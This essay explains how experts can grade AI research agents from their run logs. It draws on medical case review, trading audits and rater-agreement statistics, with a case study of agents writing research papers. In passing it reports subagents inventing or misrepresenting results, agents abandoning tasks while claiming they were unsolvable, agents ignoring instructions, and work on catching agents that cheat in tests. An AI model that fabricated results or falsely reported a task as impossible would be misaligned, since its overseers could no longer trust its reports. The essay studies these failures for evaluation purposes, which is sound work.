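# Grading AI research agents from their logs: lessons from medical case review and trading audits

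## Judging a decision from its record

AI research agents are programs, built around large language models, that carry out research with little human help. They read the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, and write up what they find. Each run leaves a log, a record of the agent's messages, stated reasoning, tool calls, code, results and notes. In expert log review, people who know the field read a log and judge the choices in it. This practice is new, but hospitals have asked doctors to judge care from patient records for decades, and investment firms review past trades to separate skill from luck. Much of what hospitals and investment firms have learned is about how such judgments go wrong.

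Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days to work and $3,000 of credit for the language model. In one log, an agent planned to build its paper on the claim that traits trained into a language model carry over to behaviours outside the training. It dropped the claim within the first ten hours of a 120-hour schedule, after an early test found no such transfer. The agents always started with their most ambitious idea and their early tests were small, so every quick rejection left them with a weaker idea.

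To judge whether an agent was wrong to drop a claim after a null result, an expert reader first needs to know how likely the test was to detect a real effect. Suppose the agent thought the claim was as likely true as false, and the test was so small that it had a 20% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A null result then lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to about 46%, which is little reason to drop it. If the test had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the same result would have lowered the probability to about 10%, and dropping the claim would look sensible.

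The reader also needs to know how much time and money a better test would have taken, how much the agent had left, and what else it could have tried. Much of this is in the log, which records each time an agent checked its remaining time and money, as it could at any moment. The agent's plan is also useful. It set aside 36 to 48 hours for comparing three methods, but the agent settled on one after five hours. The reader does not need to know whether the claim is true.

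### Decision quality and outcome

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could know at the time, regardless of the outcome. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet" and should be judged by its stakes and odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote him in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* and give the example of a 55-year-old man whose chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Without surgery he can expect ten more years, in pain. With it he can expect an average of 0.92 × 15, or 13.8 years, free of pain. Someone who dreads an immediate death might still refuse, but advising the operation is a reasonable bet, even if the man dies during it.

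A good or bad choice can lead to a good or bad result, which gives four combinations. The gamble in the table also comes from Baron and Hershey's experiments.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good choice | Medicine: a physician advises the bypass at 8% risk, and the patient recovers | Investing: someone gives up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average, and gets nothing |
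| Bad choice | Research: an agent drops a hypothesis after a test too small to detect the effect, and the hypothesis is false | Research: an agent drops a hypothesis after the same test, and the hypothesis is true |

The agent makes the same choice in both cells of the bottom row, so a reviewer who grades them differently is grading the outcome. People easily make this mistake. Baron and Hershey's volunteers rated the decision to operate lower when the patient died, though they had been given the same odds.

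Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however. Baron and Hershey sort information by whether the actor, the judge, or both have it. If the judge knows everything the actor knew, the outcome adds no information about the quality of the choice. But if the actor knew things the judge cannot see, a bad outcome is some evidence that the actor had warning of it. Patient records often have such gaps. In one case from an English review, a physician's comment on the emergency treatment of a breathless patient reads "No O2 (not documented)", which leaves unclear whether the staff withheld oxygen or gave it without recording it.

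A research log closes many but not all of these gaps, since it records the code and the results beside the stated reasons. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which a subagent, a helper to which the main agent hands part of the work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five. If it had missed one, a fair reviewer would have asked whether it could easily have checked. "What the decision-maker could know" includes what an easy check would have revealed, and for the agent that dropped its claim, a larger test was such a check.

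### Three practices that judge past decisions

In chart review, doctors or nurses judge the care of past patients from whatever records the hospital kept, such as admission notes, test results, drug charts and nurses' entries. Some reviewers count harms across thousands of admissions, and others judge whether better care would have prevented a particular death. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013), in *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, had 40 physicians review 1,566 sets of notes from 20 English hospitals, with each physician taking 30 to 40 patients from their own hospital. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, call chart review the gold standard for research on adverse events, meaning harms caused by medical care rather than by the disease. They add that automated systems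 for detecting harm rest on the same clinical judgement.

The morbidity and mortality conference is a regular hospital meeting at which staff discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. Typically a doctor from the treating team presents the case, partly from the chart and partly from memory, and colleagues ask why the team did what it did. The decision-maker is often there to answer, whereas a reviewer who reads a chart months later usually can't question the person who wrote it. The purpose is to find a lesson or change a routine more than to give a score. Hutchinson and colleagues suggested that written reviews like theirs could inform these discussions.

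In a trading audit, an investment firm's own analysts or outside consultants review its past trades using time-stamped records of orders, prices and executions. They try to estimate how much of a gain or loss came from the manager's choices, how much from the cost of carrying them out, and how much from luck. One common measure is implementation shortfall, the difference between the result a trade would have had on paper at the decision price and its actual result. Auditors can also see how a share performed after the firm decided not to buy it, because its market price is still available. In medicine, as Baron and Hershey remark, usually nobody knows what the rejected option would have brought. A hypothesis that an agent dropped is an intermediate case, because its result isn't already available but someone can pay to run the experiment.

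### Implicit, explicit and structured implicit review

Reviewers need a standard to judge a record against, and in implicit review experts use their own professional standards. One of Hutchinson and colleagues' physicians wrote "Pitiful dose of frusemide" about 20 mg of the diuretic given to a patient with heart failure. The review form did not specify a proper dose, so the physician relied on their own idea of one. A machine-learning researcher who reads a log and writes "far too few examples" is also applying their own standard.

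In explicit review, a reader checks the record against criteria written beforehand. For the dropped claim, the reader might check whether the agent stated in advance what result would make it drop the claim, and whether it repeated the test with a different random seed. A careful reader can do this with little expertise. *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) tested both methods on hospital notes. Audit staff with no clinical training did reasonably well with the criteria, although doctors provided more useful information.

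Explicit review usually brings more agreement between reviewers but captures less nuance. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, the plan for a study of weekend and weekday hospital admissions, describes this trade-off and warns that whoever picks the criteria can skew the result. In an agent's log, for example, a reviewer might check for a stated stopping rule and a test repeated with five seeds. An agent could pass both checks and still have used data in which the effect could never appear.

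Structured implicit review guides an expert's judgment with a fixed set of questions and scales. The 2013 form divided each hospital stay into admission, initial management and later management, and asked for a written comment and a score from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 6 (very best care) on each phase and on care overall. A closer model for judging single decisions comes from *What's in a Number*, in which eleven clinicians reviewed 252 transfers of nursing-home residents to emergency departments and hospitals. Using a form, they went through the same clinical facts in the same order before giving their verdicts. One verdict was whether the resident, given his or her condition at the time of transfer, could have been treated safely at a lower level of care. The phrase "at the time of transfer" means that the clinician should leave out whatever the hospital found later.

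A similar form for the dropped hypothesis might have graders record what test the agent ran, what size of effect the test could detect, how much time and money remained, and which alternatives the plan listed. They would rate the choice only after that.

### Reliability and validity

With two reviewers, the obvious check is whether they agree. Agreement between two raters is usually called reliability, and agreement between a rater and a gold standard is called validity (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014, *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*). Reliability is much easier to measure because it requires only a second reviewer.

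Agreement between reviewers does not show that their judgments are right. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, distinguish random error, which scatters judgments, from systematic bias, which pushes them all the same way. Comparing reviewers reveals random error but not a bias they share. If two reviewers both learned that thirty examples are plenty, they will consistently agree to approve an agent's test of that size, even when it is too small.

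In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents sent drafts of two papers to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one in fifteen rounds of revision. Human experts also rejected both final papers. Because both papers were poor, the researchers could not tell from this agreement whether the AI reviewer recognised quality or simply rejected everything.

A gold standard for judging decisions is hard to find. Running the dropped experiment at full scale would show whether the hypothesis was true, but not whether dropping it was sensible, because a sensible choice can still discard a true hypothesis. Graders can check some parts of the judgment independently, by calculating how large an effect a test could detect or looking up the remaining budget. The rest requires comparing experts' judgments with one another, and a plain percentage of agreement is a misleading way to measure how well they agree.

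### Kappa, and why rare faults make it low

Two reviewers will agree on some cases by luck. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *P*o is the observed proportion of agreement and *P*e the proportion that chance would give, then

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

The numerator is how far the reviewers' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed that level. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative below it.

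Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 decision points, the places in a log where the agent chose among courses of action. Each flags 10 choices as bad, including 4 that both flag.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 decisions (4 that both flag and 84 that both pass), so raw agreement is 88%. If each reviewer instead flagged 10 decisions at random, both would flag a given decision with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33.

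Kappa is low because flags are rare. When both reviewers pass nine decisions in ten, they would agree on 82% of decisions by chance, which leaves only 18 points for agreement beyond chance. If each reviewer instead flagged 50 of 100 decisions and they shared 44 of the flags, raw agreement would still be 88%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

Kappa is also unstable when faults are rare. One more shared flag, 5 instead of 4, would raise it from 0.33 to 0.44. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's cases, two raters each flag 5 items in 100, with no overlap; raw agreement is 90% and kappa is −0.05. Strahl and colleagues found a similar gap among real reviewers, 19 physicians who graded 20 medical reports for the German pension insurance. On whether a report applied accepted medical knowledge, agreement was 88.6%, but Kendall's W, a coefficient for several raters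 that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.27. Reviewers who give nearly every report the same grade would produce this pattern.

Statisticians disagree about whether the low figure is a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that experts may pass most cases because most are fine, and kappa does not credit them for recognizing this. Kappa's model of chance also assumes that raters always guess, which is a poor description of how experts behave. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the reviewers' totals. For the worked case that is (4² + 84²) / (10 × 10 + 90 × 90) = 0.86.

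The higher figure, 0.86, comes almost entirely from the 84 decisions that neither reviewer flagged. Someone who reads logs to find bad choices cares more about the 16 that at least one reviewer flagged, and both flagged 4 of those. An older remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala also describe, is to report agreement on flags and passes separately. Here, the other reviewer agreed with 8 of 20 flags (40%) and 168 of 180 passes (93%). Printing these two percentages beside kappa and the four counts gives a reader more information than any single coefficient.

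Kappa suits yes-or-no flags. For graded scores, such as a 1-to-6 rating of care, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Hutchinson and colleagues report an ICC of 0.52 for physicians scoring the same notes, so roughly half of the variation in scores reflects the patients' care and the rest comes from the reviewers and from noise.

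## How experts grade research agents' logs today

The English physicians whose scores agreed only moderately had one set of hospital notes per patient. People who grade research agents have a much longer record to read. In its post *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for AI, describes many logs as being as long as a novel. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also counts timestamps and error codes as part of the log.

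A run of several days gives graders more to review. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied ran hundreds of experiments, handed work to subagents, kept a research diary, committed code and collected reviews of their drafts by email.

The log also contains more than the agent had in view at any one moment. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long run the software condenses earlier material. Kirgis and colleagues blame this condensing for some of the instructions their agents forgot. A software bug also forced the agent's session to restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other, each time leaving the agent with only its project files and a short note about the error. To judge what the agent could have known, a grader therefore has to work out what it still had in view and what it could easily have looked up in its files.

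None of this is visible in a final score. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, although a refusal is no evidence that the agent lacked the skill. A grade of 1 out of 6 on a research paper is also hard to interpret, because an agent could get it by starting from a hopeless idea, dropping a good idea after a weak test, or running out of money before the decisive experiment.

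### Shadow evaluations

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question from their own unpublished paper as if they were reviewing a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't on the web yet, and the graders have spent months on the question.

Automatically scored benchmarks and blind peer review are more common than expert grading of logs, but they have problems that it avoids. Benchmarks need a fixed metric, which rules out open-ended questions. Peer review accepts open-ended work, but its decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit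 many machine-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

Both papers in the study were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The Personas paper asks whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper asks for a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at an approach and helped set the budgets.

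The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, software that lets a model work in a loop with tools and helpers. Besides the $3,000 for the language model, each had its own computer, access to the open web and credit for renting graphics processors. By the 120-hour deadline, both agents had submitted drafts with notes on what they would do given more time. Their own AI reviewer rated the drafts "Weak Reject", and the team gave the agents another 24 hours. The team also stepped in to patch the session bug and to ask for a rewrite because the prose was too hard to follow.

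The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), with reviewer confidence of 4 out of 5, and the TabPFN paper scored 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"), with confidence of 5 out of 5. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of traits arbitrary. He also thought one key measure might be circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then scored them by counting words typical of that trait.

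Despite their criticisms, both authors were impressed by the agents' literature search and handling of the computing, and they noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. If those hypotheses were reasonable, the problems came from later decisions.

### Grading the papers and reading the logs

The authors graded finished papers. The study's account of what went wrong along the way comes mostly from the research team, which read the logs and sorted the problems into five failure modes.

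| Failure mode | What the team found in the runs |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs | Both agents relied on hand-picked or synthetic data and settled on a direction before the evidence justified it |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | When AI reviewers attacked the basis of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats |
| Little backtracking | The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and never returned to the search |
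| Poor awareness of time and money | Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent, and one agent declared itself finished seven hours early, just after another rejection |
| Instruction drift | Both papers broke the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been told to use |

Some of these entries take more judgment than others. Anyone can check a page count or an unspent budget. But a reader who says that an agent settled on a direction too early has to judge how much evidence would have been enough, and another expert may disagree.

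Graders who have only the paper must also guess at things that a log reader could look up. As a reviewer, Nguyen asked which detector produced one of the tables, and why the agent wrote its own version of a rival method when the original code is public. Africa suspected that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. The log records the order of events, so it could confirm or refute that suspicion. But the authors knew the research question far better than most people who might read the logs. No one in the study scored individual decisions from the log.

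The graders and the log readers were not fully separate groups either. All the graders are coauthors of the study, and one of them, Stephan Rabanser, is on its core team and also coauthored the TabPFN paper. Each paper received a single review form, so nobody can calculate how closely the graders agreed. Kirgis and colleagues also don't report how often separate log readers identified the same failure mode.

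To find out whether the failures came from one model or from OpenClaw, the team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. They report nearly all the same kinds of failure. The new agent again ran tests that were too small and made no new contribution. However, it found a real dataset with the kind of shift the task was about, while the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

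Opus had left most of its budget unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly by moving from one hypothesis to the next. That left it with only a few hundred dollars for writing and nearly 100 hours it could not use. The team fairly describes both as failures to manage resources. But a category that covers both underspending and overspending will fit almost any run that goes badly, so its recurrence in the second run is weak evidence of a shared flaw. This run has no author grade, and the evidence that it failed is the team's own reading and an AI reviewer's repeated rejections of the drafts.

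### The study's own doubts

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Africa's review shows a sign of the second weakness. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. The team argues that both AI-written papers were so clearly poor that blind grading would hardly have changed the verdict. This is plausible, but the argument would not apply to a borderline paper.

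The coauthors also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some saw a lack of creativity, others poor judgment or faulty logic, and others "epistemic lock-in", meaning that an agent clings to an early conclusion. The team settled on "creative problem solving" because the task required it, and acknowledged that this was a choice. No one disputes that the TabPFN agent stopped looking for new approaches after 14 hours, but they disagree about why, and the log may not be enough to settle the question. The setup might be partly to blame, since the agents had to produce a paper and could not answer that they had found nothing worth publishing.

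The label matters for anyone who wants to fix the agent. If the problem is lock-in, a fresh start without the earlier failures in view might help. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents could have started fresh helpers for this purpose but rarely did. If the agent has run out of ideas, a fresh start would probably help less.

Finally, people who read logs may find what they expect. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they concede that this could have affected both the study's design and their reading of the logs. Before the runs, seven of the twelve coauthors asked for predictions expected that if the agents failed, the main cause would be a lack of creativity or judgment. The team later described the failure the same way.

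Some of the predictions were wrong, though. Nine respondents expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but the logs showed that the agents solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. The log readers therefore reported something most of their colleagues had not expected. But this was a plain matter of fact, while the diagnosis of poor creativity requires interpretation. Readers' expectations can more easily influence how they explain a failure than how they record one.

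Other experts can check only part of this. The team published the reviews and the survey answers, but held back the detailed TabPFN log because the original paper was still unpublished.

### What the guides say about agreement between readers

Most published advice on log analysis is about finding patterns in thousands of logs rather than judging one decision closely. The AI Security Institute's post draws on 6,390 logs of agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises, or ten attempts per model and exercise. The Institute looked at refusals and at how often agents gave up. On difficult tasks, several agents said in effect, in about 30% of their messages, that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents made a tool call on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

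The post gives no figure for agreement between readers. That hardly matters for counting tool calls, which a program can do. It matters more for judging whether an agent gave up too soon. We can't tell that from the 30% figure, because some exercises may have been beyond what the agent could do with the tools it had.

Dubois and colleagues go further. Their guide, written by staff of the AI Security Institute and several other evaluation groups, has seven steps:

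1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Explore them by hand and with software.
4. Turn the general question into signals that a reader could point to.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or language model that looks for those signals.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

In the sixth step of their guide, Dubois and colleagues say they think one careful reader is enough to label objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For subjective features, such as quality or harmfulness, they call for several readers and a statistic of agreement. They suggest combining the ratings by majority vote, structured discussion or a statistical model. They also say readers should not see the scanner's verdict or know what result the researcher hopes for. The guide leaves open how large the set of human labels should be and whether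 a yes-or-no answer works better than a scale.

Their own worked example shows how hard it is to tell an objective feature from a subjective one. They built a scanner to detect when agents refuse a task and sorted the logs into four classes, from no refusal to persistent refusal. One researcher labelled the logs alone because the team considered refusal fairly objective. The scanner matched these labels 99% of the time. But when the team reviewed the results, it found agents that had abandoned the task while claiming it was unsolvable, and it had to rewrite the definition of an indirect refusal to include them. A second reader might have exposed that gap earlier. Because only one person labelled the logs, the 99% figure doesn't measure whether another person would have read the categories the same way.

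The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the guide. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes that contribution, which grew out of work on catching agents that cheat in tests, but it too gives no figure for agreement between human readers.

### Agreement where researchers have measured it

Two studies from 2026 measured how far experts agree about agents' work, with very different results. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked six language models to plan an analysis to predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some outputs came from the model alone and others from an agent with a package of medical research tools. Two experts rated all 21 outputs on 7-point scales without knowing which were which. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation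 coefficient (ICC) of a single rating was −0.15.

The ICC is meant to be a share of variation, but its estimate can be negative. The calculation takes the spread between the outputs' average scores and subtracts the spread that disagreement alone would produce. If the outputs are all about equally good, the result can fall below zero. That seems to have happened here. The two experts were on average only 0.67 points apart on a 7-point scale, but the outputs differed so little that even this gap obscured the differences between them. The tools raised the average score by 0.39 points, less than the average gap between the experts.

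Yao and colleagues conclude that their result justifies larger studies but does not prove that the tools help. Their caution carries some weight because they work for the company whose tools they were testing. Asking the experts specifically about methods did not improve agreement much either, with an ICC of 0.02. The experts rated written outputs, not logs, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed more if they had seen how each agent reached its result.

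Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got much better agreement on a narrower question in *DMAIC-Bench*. Their agents analysed simulated factory data by the rules of Lean Six Sigma, a quality-control method in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check has passed. For example, before an analyst studies variation in a product, the gauge must be able to distinguish at least five categories. If it can't, the agent should stop or take another route. Three certified practitioners independently judged single decision points from anonymised runs.

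In a first round of 30 decision points, the experts judged whether the evidence allowed the agent to go on and whether its conduct was acceptable, mixed or unacceptable. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.81 on whether the agent could go on and 0.62 on its conduct. A second round covered 60 new decision points.

| Question in the second round | Fleiss' kappa | All three experts agreed |
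|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence allow the next step? | 0.76 | 51 of 60 |
| Does the report assert a forbidden conclusion? | 0.72 | 44 of 60 |
| Is the report complete? | 0.69 | 55 of 60 |
| Is the agent's overall course acceptable? | 0.68 | 45 of 60 |
| Does the report recommend a forbidden action? | 0.56 | 41 of 60 |

The experts were unanimous most often about completeness, yet that question has only the third-highest kappa, probably because nearly every report was complete.

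These figures are probably close to the best that a log reviewer can hope for. The experts had the same training and written rulebook and looked at one decision at a time, but they still disagreed on borderline cases. In one, the gauge could distinguish 4.82 categories, and the rule requires five. Two reviewers thought the shortfall was too small to rule out a limited analysis, and the third could not decide. Reviewers of research agents have no rulebook that sets how large a test must be before an agent can drop a hypothesis.

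The same study shows how much a grade depends on the definition of a fault. Peng and colleagues' scoring program marked an agent wrong if it ran a forbidden calculation at all, while the experts asked whether the final report relied on the result. In 17 of 32 decisions that the program marked wrong after a failed check, the experts found that the report used the invalid result. In the other 15, the agent kept the result out of its conclusions or used an alternative that the experts accepted. When the sample was weighted to match all decisions made after a failed check, the program rated 17% correct and the experts 50%.

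The order of entries in a log can also mislead graders into thinking that an agent saw a warning and ignored it. In 174 cases across the benchmark, the agent recorded the failed check and then ran the analysis that the check ruled out. But a single script can run both steps at once, and Peng and colleagues point out that the record doesn't show whether the agent looked at the check before going on.

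They also tested whether language models could replace the experts by having three models answer the same questions about the same 60 decision points. The models' kappa with the majority of the experts ranged from 0.26 to 0.60 on whether a report had acted on invalid evidence. The experts found this fault in 45% of the decisions where a check had failed, while the models found it in 30% to 72%. All three models agreed on 34 of the 60 decision points, and on those they matched the experts 88% of the time. Peng and colleagues think this is good enough to decide which cases a human should read, but not to estimate how often agents make the mistake.

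## Choosing what to review and preparing the record

Experts can't read everything, so someone has to choose their cases. Hospitals have long had nurses screen all the records and pass some on to physicians. The model for this is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which estimated how often medical care injured hospital patients in New York State in 1984.

### Nurses first, physicians second

Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, drew a random sample of records from 51 hospitals. Trained nurses and records analysts checked each record against 18 criteria, and two physicians independently read any record that met at least one. On a scale up to 6, the physicians scored their confidence that care had caused an injury that lengthened the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. An average of 4 or more counted as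 an adverse event. The physicians scored negligence the same way, which meant care below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the sample | 31,429 |
| Records the nurses and analysts screened | 30,195 |
| Records that met at least one criterion | 7,817 |
| Records the physicians read | 7,743 |
| Adverse events they identified | 1,278 |
| Adverse events they put down to negligence | 306 |

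Because of the screen, the physicians had to read only a quarter of the records, and they found about one adverse event for every six they read. Across the whole state, an estimated 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and 1.0% a negligent one. These estimates were weighted because the sample deliberately included extra records from small, risky specialties such as neurosurgery. Without the extra records, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) might have had too few cases of some kinds of injury to analyse.

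*Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals* lists the 18 criteria as Dutch nurses later used them. They include an unplanned return to the operating room, an infection caught in hospital, a cardiac arrest, an unexpected death, a complaint noted in the record and, last, "any other undesirable outcome not covered above". A nurse can spot most of these without deciding whether anyone made a mistake. Physicians had to decide that, and they found it hard. When a second team repeated the review of 318 records, agreement between the two teams had a kappa of 0.61 on whether there was an adverse event, but only 0.24 on negligence.

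### What a screen misses

Brennan and colleagues report that the screen had a sensitivity (the share of true cases a test catches) of 89%. To measure this, the researchers had supervisors screen 1% of the records again on a blank form and treated the supervisors' answers as correct. The figure therefore measures how well the analysts applied the 18 criteria, but it doesn't account for injuries that met none of them, because the physicians read only flagged records.

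A hospital in Maastricht, where nurses screen the record of every patient who dies, did check its unflagged records. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019) had the same team of nurses rescreen 50 records they had flagged and 50 they had passed, without seeing the first result. A committee of specialists then read all 100 records. The nurses flagged 20 of the 50 records they had first passed. The specialists found seven adverse events in those 50, two of them in records that the nurses had passed both times. Klein and colleagues estimated the screen's sensitivity among all the hospital's deaths at 92%. Its specificity, the share of clean records that it correctly passes, was 58%.

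Some triggers were much more consistent than others. "Unplanned return to the operating room" had a kappa of 0.78 between the two screenings. "Other patient complication" had a kappa of 0.04, and the nurses ticked it 5 times in the first round and 27 times in the second. The hospital had also narrowed its readmission trigger from twelve months to three, because the old one kept flagging patients who came back for planned chemotherapy. Someone writing triggers for research logs can expect similar differences in consistency. Two screenings of the same log will often give different answers for "gave up too early", but they will agree on "submitted with more than half the budget unspent".

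How well the screener knows the setting may matter more than the length of the list of screening criteria. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) compared two teams' reviews of the same 350 orthopaedic admissions. One team's nurse knew orthopaedics and the hospital's record system, and worked from the 18 Harvard criteria. The other team's nurse was new to that record system and worked from 53 narrower triggers, with a limit of 20 minutes per record. Of the 160 adverse events the teams eventually found between them, the first team had found 151 and the second 99 before they compared notes. The first nurse was also faster, at a median of three minutes per record against eight. The teams differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but Unbeck and colleagues name knowledge of the setting as one likely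 cause.

### Cases that ended badly

Many hospitals review only deaths because it is efficient. *Is researching adverse events in hospital deaths a good way to describe patient safety* (Baines, Langelaan and colleagues, 2015) compared 5,990 Dutch patients who died in hospital with 5,959 who left alive. Reviewers found a preventable adverse event in 5.8% of the deaths and 2.3% of the others, so a review of deaths finds preventable harm two and a half times as often.

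But only about 3% of Dutch admissions ended in death. At these rates, in 1,000 admissions, about 2 of the 30 patients who died and 22 of the 970 who survived would have had a preventable event. A hospital that reviewed only the records of patients who died would miss more than nine in ten of the patients who had a preventable event.

It would also get a distorted picture of what goes wrong. Among patients who died, 28% of preventable events arose in diagnosis and 30% in surgery, which suggests the two need about equal attention. Among patients who left hospital alive, 13% arose in diagnosis and 54% in surgery. Much of the difference arises because fewer of the patients who died had been on surgical wards.

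Selecting cases by bad outcome also misses bad decisions that turned out well. Brennan and colleagues count a drug reaction as negligent if the doctor gave the drug despite a known sensitivity. If another doctor makes the same mistake and the patient doesn't react, the review finds no adverse event. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure only the consequences of negligence, not its amount. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* adapted the Harvard method to look for incidents that caused no harm, but the nurse still started from a list of 18 criteria, and most of the Harvard criteria describe something that went wrong for the patient.

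In research, the equivalent would be to read only the logs of runs whose papers reviewers rejected. An agent that dropped a false hypothesis after a weak test, and was right only by luck, might never come up for review. A screen for logs therefore needs triggers based on the agent's conduct as well as its results. Possible triggers, based on the failures Kirgis and colleagues describe, include dropping a hypothesis after a single experiment and trying no new approach after the first day. A program can check for both.

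### Drawing a sample of runs

Suppose a laboratory has logs from 200 runs and wants to know how many contain a serious bad decision. Its screen flags 40 runs, and its experts have time to read 80. They read all 40 flagged runs and a random 40 of the 160 unflagged ones.

| | Runs | Read | Bad decision found | Each run read stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 24 | 1 run | 24 |
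| Not flagged | 160 | 40 | 6 | 4 runs | 24 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 30 | | 48 |

If the experts had read only the flagged runs, they would have found bad decisions in 60% of them and might have thought the screen worked well. The sample of unflagged runs shows that the screen missed about half of the faulty runs. Pooling all 80 runs would give a fault rate of 38% (30 of 80), which is too high because flagged runs are over-represented. Counting each unflagged run four times corrects for this and gives 24% (48 of 200).

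This estimate is rough. With 6 faulty runs in a sample of 40, the number among all 160 unflagged runs could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47. Even a sample with no faulty runs would leave some doubt, because if ten of the 160 were faulty, a random sample of 40 would miss all ten about 5% of the time.

The laboratory could instead read 80 runs chosen at random from the 200. The estimate would be about as precise, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points for either sample. But the experts could expect to find only 19 faulty runs instead of 30, so they would have fewer bad decisions to learn from. The mixed sample is better here because the screen's flags are better than chance. If they were not, the random sample would be simpler and more precise.

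The weights work only if every run had a known chance of selection, fixed before anyone started reading. A log that a colleague adds because it looked interesting has no known chance of selection, so the experts can discuss it but have to leave it out of the estimate.

Missing logs need attention too. Brennan and colleagues went back to six hospitals to look for 326 records they hadn't found the first time, and recovered 154. The adverse event rate in these was 2.5%, lower than in the main sample, which reassured them. A run that crashed and left half a log may well have more problems than the others, so it should stay on the list that the sample is drawn from.

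### Whole runs or single decisions

An expert needs a long time to read a whole log, and most of it may not be in dispute, so reviewers can sample decision points instead. Chen, Chen and Luximon (2026), in *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search*, did this for agents that look for small details in large images. At each decision point, the agent either settles for what it has seen or zooms in for another look. Across 3,227 runs, the agent settled 7,696 times and looked again 1,131 times. The researchers replayed 1,862 of these choices both ways to see which did better after accounting for the extra effort of looking again.

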